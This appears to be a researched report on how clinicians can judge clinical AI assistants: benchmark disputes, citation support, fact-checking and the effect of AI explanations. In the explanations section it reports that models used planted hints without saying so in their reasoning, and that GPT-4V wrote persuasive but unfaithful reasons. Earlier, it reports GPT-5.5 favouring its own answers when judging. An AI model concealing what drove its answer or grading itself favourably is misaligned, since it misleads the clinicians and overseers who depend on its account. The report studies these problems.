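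*Using full agreement across multiple large language models* describes a way to guard against screening errors in which several LLMs judge the same abstracts and reviewers rely on the verdict only when the models all agree. The protection depends on how much the models' mistakes differ, just as a doctor's review protects against an AI's errors only where the doctor does not share them. Cochrane and three partner organisations said in 2025 that authors may use AI in their reviews as long as they disclose it and remain responsible for the result.

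Otto-SR records a decision on every study, so outsiders can count its mistakes. The mistakes of an assistant that answers in seconds are much harder to count, and researchers have mostly asked physicians which answers they prefer.

### Two evaluations with opposite winners

In June 2026, two teams compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose models and came to opposite conclusions. In *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (*Nature Medicine*), Vishwanath and colleagues (2026) also tested UpToDate Expert AI, the LLM assistant from the makers of UpToDate. Feng and colleagues, whose main result appears in the first section, called their question set Real-POCQi.

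| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100 from a hospital's own ChatGPT system | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| Other questions | 500 from MedQA, 500 from HealthBench | 187 from HealthBench |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched to questions by specialty |
| Their task | Score each answer by itself | Compare two answers |
| General-purpose models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
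| Access to OpenEvidence | By hand in a browser, last in February 2026 | By software, June 2026 |
| Rated higher | General-purpose models | OpenEvidence |

MedQA consists of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The general-purpose models answered between 90.2% and 97.4% of them correctly, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The gap was wider on HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded on criteria written by physicians, where the general-purpose models scored 77 to 88 out of 100 and the two medical products 62.6 and 61.3. On the real questions, physicians gave the general-purpose models averages of 3.52 to 3.62 out of 4, OpenEvidence 3.24 and UpToDate 3.17. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above ordinary search results, got 3.27. UpToDate declined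 to answer 19% of the questions, which counts against it in such a test but may be right when there isn't enough evidence.

The exam and HealthBench results are the weaker part of the study. Both sets of questions are public, so the models may have been trained on them. OpenAI created HealthBench, and in the first version of the study, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues' *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), an OpenAI model did all the grading and another OpenAI model won. After a peer reviewer objected, the researchers added the real questions and the physicians, and had the three competing general-purpose LLMs grade HealthBench as a panel.

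The real questions are better evidence, but each team took them from users of one kind of product, and that kind of product won. Doctors may ask a hospital chatbot for different things than they ask OpenEvidence for. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because OpenEvidence also won by 14.1 percentage points on accuracy when Feng and colleagues had physicians judge answers to the HealthBench questions. AI judges don't fully explain it either. LLMs generally picked the same winner as the physicians when Feng and colleagues gave them the same comparisons, although GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers.

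Presentation probably explains part of the disagreement between the two tests. Vishwanath and colleagues found OpenEvidence about as correct as the others, but its lowest mark was for clarity, at 2.84 out of 4, and they concluded that its weakness was communication, not knowledge. Feng and colleagues displayed all answers in the same format. Answer length also mattered. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons, and its accuracy rating was far behind in those cases but about even when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answer was shorter. The versions tested also differed, and some of the disagreement may reflect improvements to OpenEvidence in the four months between the tests.

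The physicians in both studies had no answer key for the real questions, and they often disagreed with each other. In Feng and colleagues' study, physicians took a median of 127 seconds to read two answers and rate them on five qualities. A specialist could notice an odd recommendation in that time, but could hardly look anything up. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8 points, was on source quality, even though the physicians in that part of the study saw the answers without their citations. Many preferences were also mild. When Feng and colleagues counted only answers that physicians rated "much better", the lead on accuracy shrank from 24.7 to 9.6 points.

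Both teams had ties to the companies involved. In the first version of the *Nature Medicine* study, senior author Eric Oermann disclosed consulting for Google, which makes Gemini, and owning shares in three other companies. OpenEvidence alleged "a massive undisclosed conflict of interest" and demanded a retraction and an apology. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports OpenEvidence's claim that the researchers had asked for access to its software for a competing in-house product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by the results and had disclosed its interests as the journal and the university required. UpToDate criticized the study's method, saying that the sample was small, that others could not reproduce it, and that there was no rigorous clinical standard for a right answer.

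Feng and colleagues do not work for OpenEvidence, and the statistician analysed the data without knowing which system was which. But the company that ran the survey and paid the physicians also helped plan the data collection and supplied the questions. It sent out the survey four days after the *Nature Medicine* paper appeared. About half of the physicians already had OpenEvidence accounts, and they favoured it on accuracy by 33.8 points, compared with 22.6 points among the rest.

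The two studies do not establish that either kind of system is generally better. Their results fit how Adam Rodman, a Harvard physician who took part in neither, uses these systems. He told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a difficult case. The computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi said in the same article that there is too little evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' health.

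### What the doctor cannot see

A doctor who reads an answer can see the text and the links, but not the index behind them. Nobes, Sanders and colleagues report in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual* that OpenEvidence draws on partners including the *New England Journal of Medicine* and Cochrane. A licence can give the software the full paper instead of only the abstract, so a company's contracts may affect which trials its software describes in detail. Lotan and colleagues found that the concentration of references in particular journals varied by specialty. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this concentration reflects where the best research appears and how much reflects the contracts.

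TechTarget reports that the makers of OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI do not disclose which base models they use. A doctor who uses one assistant to check the other therefore cannot tell whether both run on the same model. If they do, they may well make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Updates to OpenEvidence are just as hard to follow. The platform changes continuously, and *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* gives this as a reason why evaluations from different dates are hard to compare.

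OpenEvidence's commercial interests are partly public. The company sells advertisements, and it raised $250 million from investors early in 2026 at a valuation of $12 billion, according to TechTarget. DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* lists Mayo Clinic Platform, part of the hospital group, among the company's investors. This doesn't prove that money affects the app's answers, and neither of the two evaluations tested whether it does. Outsiders could test this by asking the app matched questions about drugs whose makers advertise on it and rival drugs whose makers don't, and checking which ones it recommends.

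Drug companies could also influence an assistant without buying advertisements, because they pay for much of the research in its index. A 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-funded studies of drugs and devices reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Many members of the International Society for Medical Publication Professionals help drug companies publish their trials, and Nobes and colleagues report that OpenEvidence was one of the most discussed topics at the society's 2026 meeting. Drug companies now have a reason to write papers that retrieval software will find and rank highly. An assistant with no advertisers could still base its answer to the question about Voluven on CRYSTMAS, a trial that the drug's manufacturer paid for.

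## What a clinician can check: citations and single claims

A doctor reading an answer about Voluven cannot inspect the index behind it but can open the links. In *When fluency outpaces provenance*, Peng and Feng (2026) separate three questions about a cited source: whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation and what the user intends to do. A source that exists and supports the claim can still mislead. For example, the FLASH trial exists and supports the claim that surgical patients did about as well on starch as on saline, but it does not suit the situation of a doctor whose patient has sepsis.

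### Whether the source exists

*High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, a 2023 audit, examined 115 references that ChatGPT supplied for short medical papers. ChatGPT had invented 47% of them and got details wrong in another 46%. It wrote the references from what it had learned in training, without looking anything up.

Retrieval has largely eliminated invented references, because the software takes each reference from a document it has fetched. Lotan and colleagues gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts across five specialties. They confirmed no fabrications among its 4,979 references, but found three abstracts with attribution errors. If OpenEvidence invented as few as three in every 5,000 references, a sample of that size would have had a 95% chance of containing at least one.

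In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), Carl and colleagues had 30 urologists compare ChatGPT with UroBot, a urology chatbot that retrieves guidelines, on ten cancer cases. ChatGPT's citations were non-existent or outdated 28% of the time, and 83% gave no specific section, so a clinician checking a long guideline would have to search for the relevant passage. UroBot gave the subsection and page and showed a preview of the text. The urologists rated its sources as verifiable 84% of the time, compared with 35% for ChatGPT.

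### Whether the source supports the claim

Citation support means the cited source backs the claim it is attached to. Wu, Wu and colleagues measured it with a program called SourceCheckup in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (2025). One LLM writes medical questions, and the model under test answers them with sources. The program then splits each answer into single statements, downloads the sources, and has an LLM judge whether any of them supports each statement. In an earlier version of the paper, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the LLM judge agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time.

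Wu and colleagues found that between 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, contained at least one statement that the sources did not support. For GPT-4o with web search, one of the better models, about 30% of statements lacked support and nearly half of answers were not fully supported. The models they tested are now old.

Those two figures for GPT-4o can also be used to roughly estimate how often a spot check would find a problem. If answers are equally long and all the unsupported statements are in half of them, about 60% of the statements in that half lack support. A doctor who checks one statement at random in one of those answers has about a 60% chance of finding a problem, and one who checks two has about an 84% chance. Spot checks are much less likely to find a single mistake. If one of an answer's seven statements is wrong, checking two at random finds it only 29% of the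 time.

A claim can be correct even if the cited source does not support it. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* (2025), experts judged 245 statements by a cancer assistant built on GPT-4. They found 91.0% correct, 6.5% incorrect and 2.4% potentially harmful. The assistant cited the relevant guidelines accurately only 75.5% of the time, so some correct advice evidently came with the wrong source.

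*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) has examples of both kinds of mismatch. An LLM judge compared 200 claims about rare diseases with the papers cited for them and found two contradictions. In one, the claim was correct but the paper concerned a different nerve disease with similar symptoms. In the other, the system wrote that about 6% of patients had a certain antibody and cited a paper whose abstract gives 4.2%. That paper was real and covered the right disease and antibody, so a doctor who followed the link would have noticed the mistake only by comparing the numbers.

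Experts don't always agree on whether a text supports a claim. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, three experts checked single facts against summaries of cancer research. Their agreement was 0.43 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One reason for disagreement is that many claims are vague. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), medical experts compared claims from Reddit with abstracts of randomised trials, and their verdicts often depended on what they took the writer to mean. The claim "Zinc should be monitored after bariatric surgery" is also ambiguous, because a source that recommends testing patients with symptoms supports it on one reading but not on another.

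### Whether the claim is right for this patient

The patient in the first section had part of her stomach removed and did not have a bypass. Advice to test zinc every year after a bypass could accurately reflect a real guideline and still not apply to her. An assistant that receives only the typed question has no information about which operation she had unless the doctor includes it.

Software that reads the patient's record can do some of these checks. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for such systems, splits a report into single claims, such as a laboratory value, a dose or the order of two events. A claim counts as supported only if the cited entry backs it, belongs to the right patient and hospital stay, and fits the relevant time. A normal creatinine from last year's admission would not support a claim that the kidneys are working normally today.

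The record does not contain everything that matters, though. It may not show that the patient has been vomiting since yesterday or that she would refuse dialysis. The doctor can judge whether advice fits the patient much better than whether the literature supports it, and can often judge the fit without opening a link.

### What citations did to 46 physicians' decisions

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured what physicians did after reading the citations, whereas studies of citation support measure the software. They built CORA, a dermatology assistant that searches guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the passages it finds are sufficient, and searches up to two more times if they aren't. Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model that a hospital can run on its own computers, generated the answers.

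The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. They first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, marked whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. The researchers had told them to judge support separately from whether they believed CORA's answer.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The two reliance fractions were almost equal overall, but they differed sharply with the physician's own view of the citations:

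| Physician's view of the citations | Switched to CORA's right answer | Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All cases | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

When physicians saw support, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues consider this the main danger. They think a passage about the right disease and drug can make an answer look proven without containing evidence for it.

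Physicians rejected right advice 61 times, a larger loss than the 17 times they gave up a right answer because of wrong advice. (CORA had given the same answer in the other six cases where they gave up a right one, so wrong advice cannot explain those.) CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better by copying it. They rejected so much right advice that they could not have matched CORA even by resisting every one of its errors.

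A lack of visible support was not a good reason to overrule CORA either. In the 75 disagreements where the physician saw no support and one side was right, CORA was right 50 times and the physician 25 times. Where the physician saw support, CORA was right 121 times and the physician 23 times, so physicians were right to lean towards the advice when they saw support for it. But seeing support did little to help them tell CORA's right answers from its wrong ones, since they then followed 77% of the right advice and 65% of the wrong advice.

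That comparison depends on very few cases. The 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% for the 8 of 23 and 79% to 100% for the 23 of 25. The physicians also decided for themselves whether the passages supported the answer, and nobody assigned good or bad citations at random. A physician already partly persuaded by CORA's answer may have read the passages more generously, so the persuasion may have caused the perceived support. To settle this, researchers would have to pair right and wrong answers at random with passages that support them, only match the topic, or contradict them.

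The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the citations. Reconsidering the question probably contributed little on its own, since no physician arrived at the right answer in the 44 cases where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first. The researchers also excluded more than half of the original questions because CORA had not found enough evidence for them, and citations are most likely to be weak on those questions.

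The 2008 sepsis guideline supported giving starch, so a doctor who read it correctly would have found support for harmful advice. Chanda and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that no source could truly have supported CORA's wrong answers. The warning sign would have been the guideline's date. In the experiment, the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbook so that physicians would judge only the text, but this also removed clues that a doctor would normally have.

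In other respects, checking was easier for the physicians than it is in practice. The relevant sentences were highlighted, and they had to rate every passage before going on. Few people check sources when they don't have to. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an earlier experiment in which participants opened at least one linked source only 22 to 28% of the time. Peng and Feng suggest that when checking takes effort, people may treat the presence of citations as a reason to stop checking. Chanda and colleagues cite a study of non-experts in which even randomly chosen citations raised trust.

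People check the evidence when it is easy to reach. Warren and colleagues showed 208 online workers an AI's verdicts on news claims, with the evidence one click away in the same window. The workers overwhelmingly named the evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the evidence less when the AI also gave a written explanation.

Retrieval adds less to accuracy as models improve. On the multiple-choice questions, CORA raised the score of Gemma 3, the weakest model Chanda and colleagues tested, from 76.9% to 85.5%, but it raised GPT-5's score only from 92.7% to 93.0%. GPT-5 gained more on case reports published after the models' training, improving from 77.1% to 80.5%. When the model is strong and the question is familiar, a citation is useful mainly because the doctor can check it.

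### Checking one claim at a time

An answer with several claims and a list of references at the end is hard to check, because the doctor must first work out which reference belongs to which claim. Atomic fact-checking has software do this. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, describe a version for cancer guidelines that ran on GPT-4o. Applied to the question about Voluven, it would work like this:

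1. The model retrieves passages and writes an answer.
2. It splits the answer into atomic facts, the smallest statements that make sense by themselves. One might be "In the 6S trial, 43% of patients on starch died within 90 days."
3. For each fact, the software retrieves seven new passages, and the model marks the fact true or false. A passage on 6S gives 51% for starch and 43% for the salt solution, so the fact is false.
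4. The model rewrites the false fact and tests it again, up to three times.
5. It rewrites the whole answer with the corrected facts.

The doctor can then see each fact next to the passage the software ranks as most relevant. In one test, the software ranked the correct passage first 75% of the time and in its top three 91.9% of the time.

Vladika and colleagues had medical experts check the fact-checking software's results on four sets of questions. The software caught 78% of the false facts in the set used to develop it, but only 46 to 52% in the other three. It seldom raised false alarms. The hardest set came from 40 real patients whose cases a hospital's cancer specialists had discussed together. On that set, the software improved half of the answers and made 7.5% worse. On the neurology questions, it improved 7.7% of the answers and made 3% worse.

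A fact that has passed such a check may therefore still be wrong. If 10% of facts are false and the software catches and corrects 46% of those, 5.4% of all the facts are still false. An answer with seven facts, the median in these tests, then has about a one in three chance of containing at least one false fact, if errors are independent.

This method misses some errors. The software compares claims with its own collection of documents, so a claim from an outdated guideline passes if that guideline is in the collection. The same model writes and checks the answer, and may misread a passage the same way both times. The software also tests only what the answer contains, so it can't detect omissions, such as a missing warning about the kidneys.

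Simpler methods may correct answers as well as fact-checking does. On a separate set of guideline questions, Vladika and colleagues compared fact-checking with self-refine, in which a model criticises its own answer and then rewrites it. Self-refine did better with GPT-4o, the two were about equal with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and fact-checking did better with two small open models. However, self-refine doesn't link each fact to a passage.

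Some of the same researchers tested how those links affect trust in *Atomic fact-checking increases clinician trust* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings. Splitting recommendations into single claims and linking them to guidelines raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The average rating rose by 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of explaining a recommendation.

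It is unclear whether the clinicians were right to trust the recommendations more. Adams and colleagues' summary of the findings gives no separate results for wrong recommendations and does not report whether clinicians made better decisions. If trust rose as much for wrong recommendations as for right ones, the format would increase overreliance. The CORA results make this a real possibility. Vladika and colleagues cite the trial as evidence relevant to trustworthiness, but it measured only trust. To test whether the format helps clinicians check recommendations or only reassures them, a trial could put one false claim into some of the recommendations and count how often clinicians find it.

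### What checking costs and when it pays

Chanda and colleagues estimated that their 16 questions would take 20 to 30 minutes, or 75 to 113 seconds each, including the time to answer alone. So checking a claim might take about a minute when short, highlighted passages are on the same screen. Finding the right paragraph in a full paper takes longer, and four minutes is a reasonable guess. Thorough checking is slower still. *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews* reports that evaluating and fact-checking LLM answers to background questions took 10 to 60 minutes per review.

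The table applies the one-minute and four-minute figures to a single answer. OpenEvidence gave about 33 references per prompt in Lotan and colleagues' study.

| What the doctor checks | Passage on screen | Paper to open and search |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 references | 33 minutes | 132 minutes |
| All seven claims in an answer | 7 minutes | 28 minutes |
| The one claim that decides the matter | 1 minute | 4 minutes |

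Only the check in the last row is realistic in a 20-minute consultation. For the Voluven question, the doctor can check just the claim that starch harms patients with sepsis, because nothing else in the answer would change which fluid the patient gets.

Whether even that check is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the claim is wrong, d the probability that the check reveals this and changes the decision, H the harm avoided, and c the cost of checking. The check pays when

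p × d × H > c.

If p is 5%, d is 50%, and the check takes four minutes, H must be worth more than 4 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 160 minutes of the doctor's time. With the passage already on the screen, the threshold falls to 40 minutes. Sparing a well patient one unnecessary zinc test is not worth 40 minutes that the doctor could spend on other patients, but avoiding a fluid that led to eight more deaths per hundred patients in the 6S trial is worth far more than 160.

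The formula assumes that checking never does harm. In the CORA study, physicians who found no support for a right answer kept their own wrong one in 33 of 50 cases. If this happens often, checking can do harm beyond the time it takes, so a doctor who finds no support should look further before dismissing the advice.

Software can do some of the checking. Vladika and colleagues' method takes none of the doctor's attention, but it is slower and more expensive than writing the answer alone because it uses about ten times as much computation. It also misses about half of the false facts, so when the stakes are high, the doctor still has reason to check the claim that the decision depends on.

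Doctors can also save time by checking mainly when the answer differs from their first opinion. CORA's answer differed from the physician's first choice in 30 to 36% of decisions. At four minutes a check, checking only those answers would have averaged less than a minute and a half per question. The physician would have missed cases in which both made the same mistake, at most 6% of the total. But this works only for a doctor who has a first opinion. An emergency physician who asks about a rare skin disease may have none, and has to decide what to check by how much harm a wrong answer could do.

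## What explanations do to a clinician's judgement

A citation lets a doctor compare advice with evidence from outside the system. An explanation offers a reason why the system gave that advice, and the doctor can accept or reject the advice depending on how good the reason is. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a 2025 review, reports that clinicians mainly want to know which features of the patient counted towards the result, but also how certain it is and which earlier cases were similar. In several large experiments, though, explanations had more effect on how much advice people followed than on how well they picked out the good advice.

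### How explanations are made

Feature weights state how much each item of patient data moved a prediction. One common method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a sepsis score gives the average patient a 10% risk. Adding only the fact that this patient's lactate is high would raise the risk to 20%, adding only the low blood pressure would raise it to 15%, and adding both raises it to 40%. The method adds the two facts in each possible order and averages the changes:

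lactate: [(20 − 10) + (40 − 15)] / 2 = 17.5 points

blood pressure: [(15 − 10) + (40 − 20)] / 2 = 12.5 points

Together, the features' weights make up the 30 points between 10% and 40%. With 20 features, there are more than two billion billion possible orders in which to add them, so the software usually estimates the average. A doctor who knows that the lab mishandled the lactate sample can see from the weights that the score depended heavily on it. But the weights describe the model's arithmetic, not the illness, so they don't show that lowering the lactate would make the patient safer.

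A heat map colours the parts of an image that most raised the score for a diagnosis. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works on a late layer of a neural network, where each learned pattern has its own coarse grid, often 7 squares by 7, showing where in the image the pattern occurs. The software weights each grid by how strongly the score responds to that pattern, adds the grids together, drops negative values, and stretches the result over the image. The map shows where the network found something but not what it found. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) gives the example of a highlighted area that contains both suspicious skin and a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark. Such marks can be associated with cancer in the training photographs, and the user cannot tell whether the network reacted to the mark or the skin.

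Software can also show earlier cases that resemble the present one. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the software retrieves the labelled images with the closest lists. If six of the ten closest are melanomas and four are harmless moles, a doctor who sees all ten will realise that it is a close call. But in an experiment on skin disease, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, showed only similar images with the same label as the prediction, which makes a close call look clear.

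Some models need no separate explanation because a person can read them in full. 2HELPS2B, a score for the risk of seizures in hospital patients, adds up points for six findings, mostly from a recording of the brain's electrical activity. A total of 0 means a risk of about 5%, and a total of 3 means about 50%. Readers can also find mistakes in such models. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a readable model of the risk of dying from pneumonia in which asthma appeared to lower the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have discharged patients who needed that care. The researchers could correct the asthma term because they could see it.

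An LLM can write out its reasons in sentences. Doing so before answering is called chain-of-thought, and it tends to improve answers to hard questions because each later word depends on the earlier ones. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that some products hide this text from the user or show only a summary by a smaller model.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

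An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the reader. A dermatologist can judge from experience whether a reason for suspecting melanoma is plausible. To judge whether it is faithful, someone has to experiment on the model, for example by changing the feature cited in the explanation and checking whether the prediction changes.

In an experiment by Xu and colleagues, one neural network predicted from a photograph whether a mole was a melanoma, and a separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for the prediction. When the network wrongly called one harmless mole a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." This reason is persuasive because asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but it played no part in the prediction, which the network had already made. The network may have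 responded to the mole's shape or to something else in the photograph, and GPT-4V had no information about which.

The same gap can occur when one model writes both the answer and the reasons. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, but a similar problem could arise in a clinic if the notes included a referring doctor's guess. The model could adopt the guess and then list findings that seem to lead to it.

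Heat maps can fail in a similar way. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change completely. Grad-CAM passed this test, but some other methods produced maps that hardly changed, so those maps mostly traced the outlines in the picture.

Clinicians can usually judge an explanation only by how plausible it seems. In interviews for *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, radiologists most trusted the type of explanation that matched clinical reasoning.

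A doctor needs a faithful explanation to find out whether a system works in a sound way, but not to decide whether its advice suits a patient. For that decision, the doctor can use any reason that is true and relevant. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. OpenAI's o3 first chose adenosine, the usual drug, then looked up a guideline, found that adenosine can cause dangerous narrowing of the airways in people with asthma, and recommended verapamil. A doctor can check the asthma with the patient and the warning in the guideline. If both are right, they are good reasons to avoid adenosine even if the explanation misdescribes how o3 reached its answer.

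### Experiments before LLM explanations

Regulators have suggested that explanations could protect clinicians from biased models. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *JAMA* in 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. They assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They judged two cases alone, six with an AI model's predictions, and one with advice from an imaginary colleague.

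The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. About half of the participants also saw a heat map of the areas behind each prediction. For the biased models, it highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age, according to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table gives the change from that figure in percentage points:

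| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the misplaced highlights and stop relying on the predictions. The highlights were meaningful evidence of the bias, since they marked the bones that indicated the patient's age. Perhaps the participants did not look closely, or perhaps they saw the highlights but did not recognise them as a warning. To benefit, a clinician had to work out that the model was using bone density as a stand-in for age, which is a lot to ask in an online survey or on a busy ward.

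A 2022 experiment with 220 US physicians compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. Local explanations concern the case at hand, and in this experiment they were boxes around the suspicious areas. Global explanations concern how a system works in general. Physicians in that group saw a typical X-ray of the proposed diagnosis, with a note that the system compares images with such examples. The AI was simulated, and its advice was right in six of each physician's eight cases.

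When the advice was right, physicians were correct 92.8% of the time if they saw boxes and 85.3% if they saw a typical X-ray. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that may be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes also agreed with the advice more readily, whether it was right or wrong. Over six cases with right advice and two with wrong advice, accuracy works out at 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical X-rays. A physician who agreed with all the advice would have scored 75%. The boxes therefore seem to have helped mainly by making physicians quicker to agree. The experiment had no group without explanations, and radiologists drew the boxes by hand, so the boxes marked what an expert would point to, not what any model had used.

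Other early studies could not have detected overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit but tested only correct advice. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI*, the explanations used the same signs that dermatologists use. They raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses and their trust in the system, but not their diagnostic accuracy.

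### Reasons written by an LLM

Xu and colleagues gave 623 people without medical training 12 photographs each and asked them to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The network was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction, and three of the four groups also saw a heat map, similar images or GPT-4V's written reasons. Overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table gives the change for each group in percentage points:

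| Added to the prediction | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All 12 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4V's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a format helped people with right advice, the more it harmed them with wrong advice. GPT-4V's reasons came out ahead only because the network was right five times out of six. Compared with the bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the network was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If q is the share of cases in which the network is right, and people react in the same way at any q, the reasons pay when

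4.8q > 6.5(1 − q), or q > 0.58.

If the network had been right only half the time, people would have done worse with its bare prediction than on their own, and worse still with the written reasons. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups, but the extra harm from GPT-4V's reasons when the network was wrong was statistically significant. GPT-4V dates from 2023, and the researchers note that their instructions may have encouraged it to sound confident.

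The second part of the study gave 153 primary care physicians the much harder task of naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph, without the patient's history. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time before they saw any advice, and advice raised that by about 21.5 points. The prediction alone raised accuracy most, by 25.8 points, and GPT-4V's reasons raised it least, by 17.7, though this difference could be due to chance. Wrong advice had almost no effect on accuracy in any group, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to it. Xu's explanation, reported in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, is that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, so they catch a bad explanation.

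The physicians were rarely right before they saw the AI's advice, however, so wrong advice could do little to lower their accuracy. Each saw wrong advice in about 2.5 cases, or about 380 decisions in total. If they were right at first in 11.5% of those, wrong advice could have led them to abandon a right answer in only about 44, or 11 for each of the four formats. Switching from one wrong diagnosis to another would not have affected the result. The physicians also often didn't follow correct advice. The AI was right in about 79% of cases, but after seeing its prediction, they ranked the right diagnosis first in only 33% and among their three choices in about 60%. Apparently many of them ranked the AI's suggestion below their own.

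Xu and colleagues' comparison with 320 medical students, who did the same task, is better evidence that expertise helps. The students were somewhat more likely than the physicians to be right only where the AI was right. GPT-4V's reasons also had one benefit for the physicians, whose confidence tracked their accuracy better with the reasons (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08).

The strongest evidence for written reasons comes from an experiment with radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases from short descriptions and scans. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief comments, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.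 The group given step-by-step reasons was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the group without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than the group given little or no explanation, and 9.7 points more accurate than the group given the list.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians notice the model's errors. But GPT-4 was also right more often in that format, in 80% of cases compared with 75% when it gave a short answer, so the radiologists' better advice may account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. Among only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step group scored 94.0%, the list group 95.8% and the short-answer group 89.6%, and the step-by-step format had no significant advantage. A different analysis, which kept all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, still favoured the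 step-by-step format.

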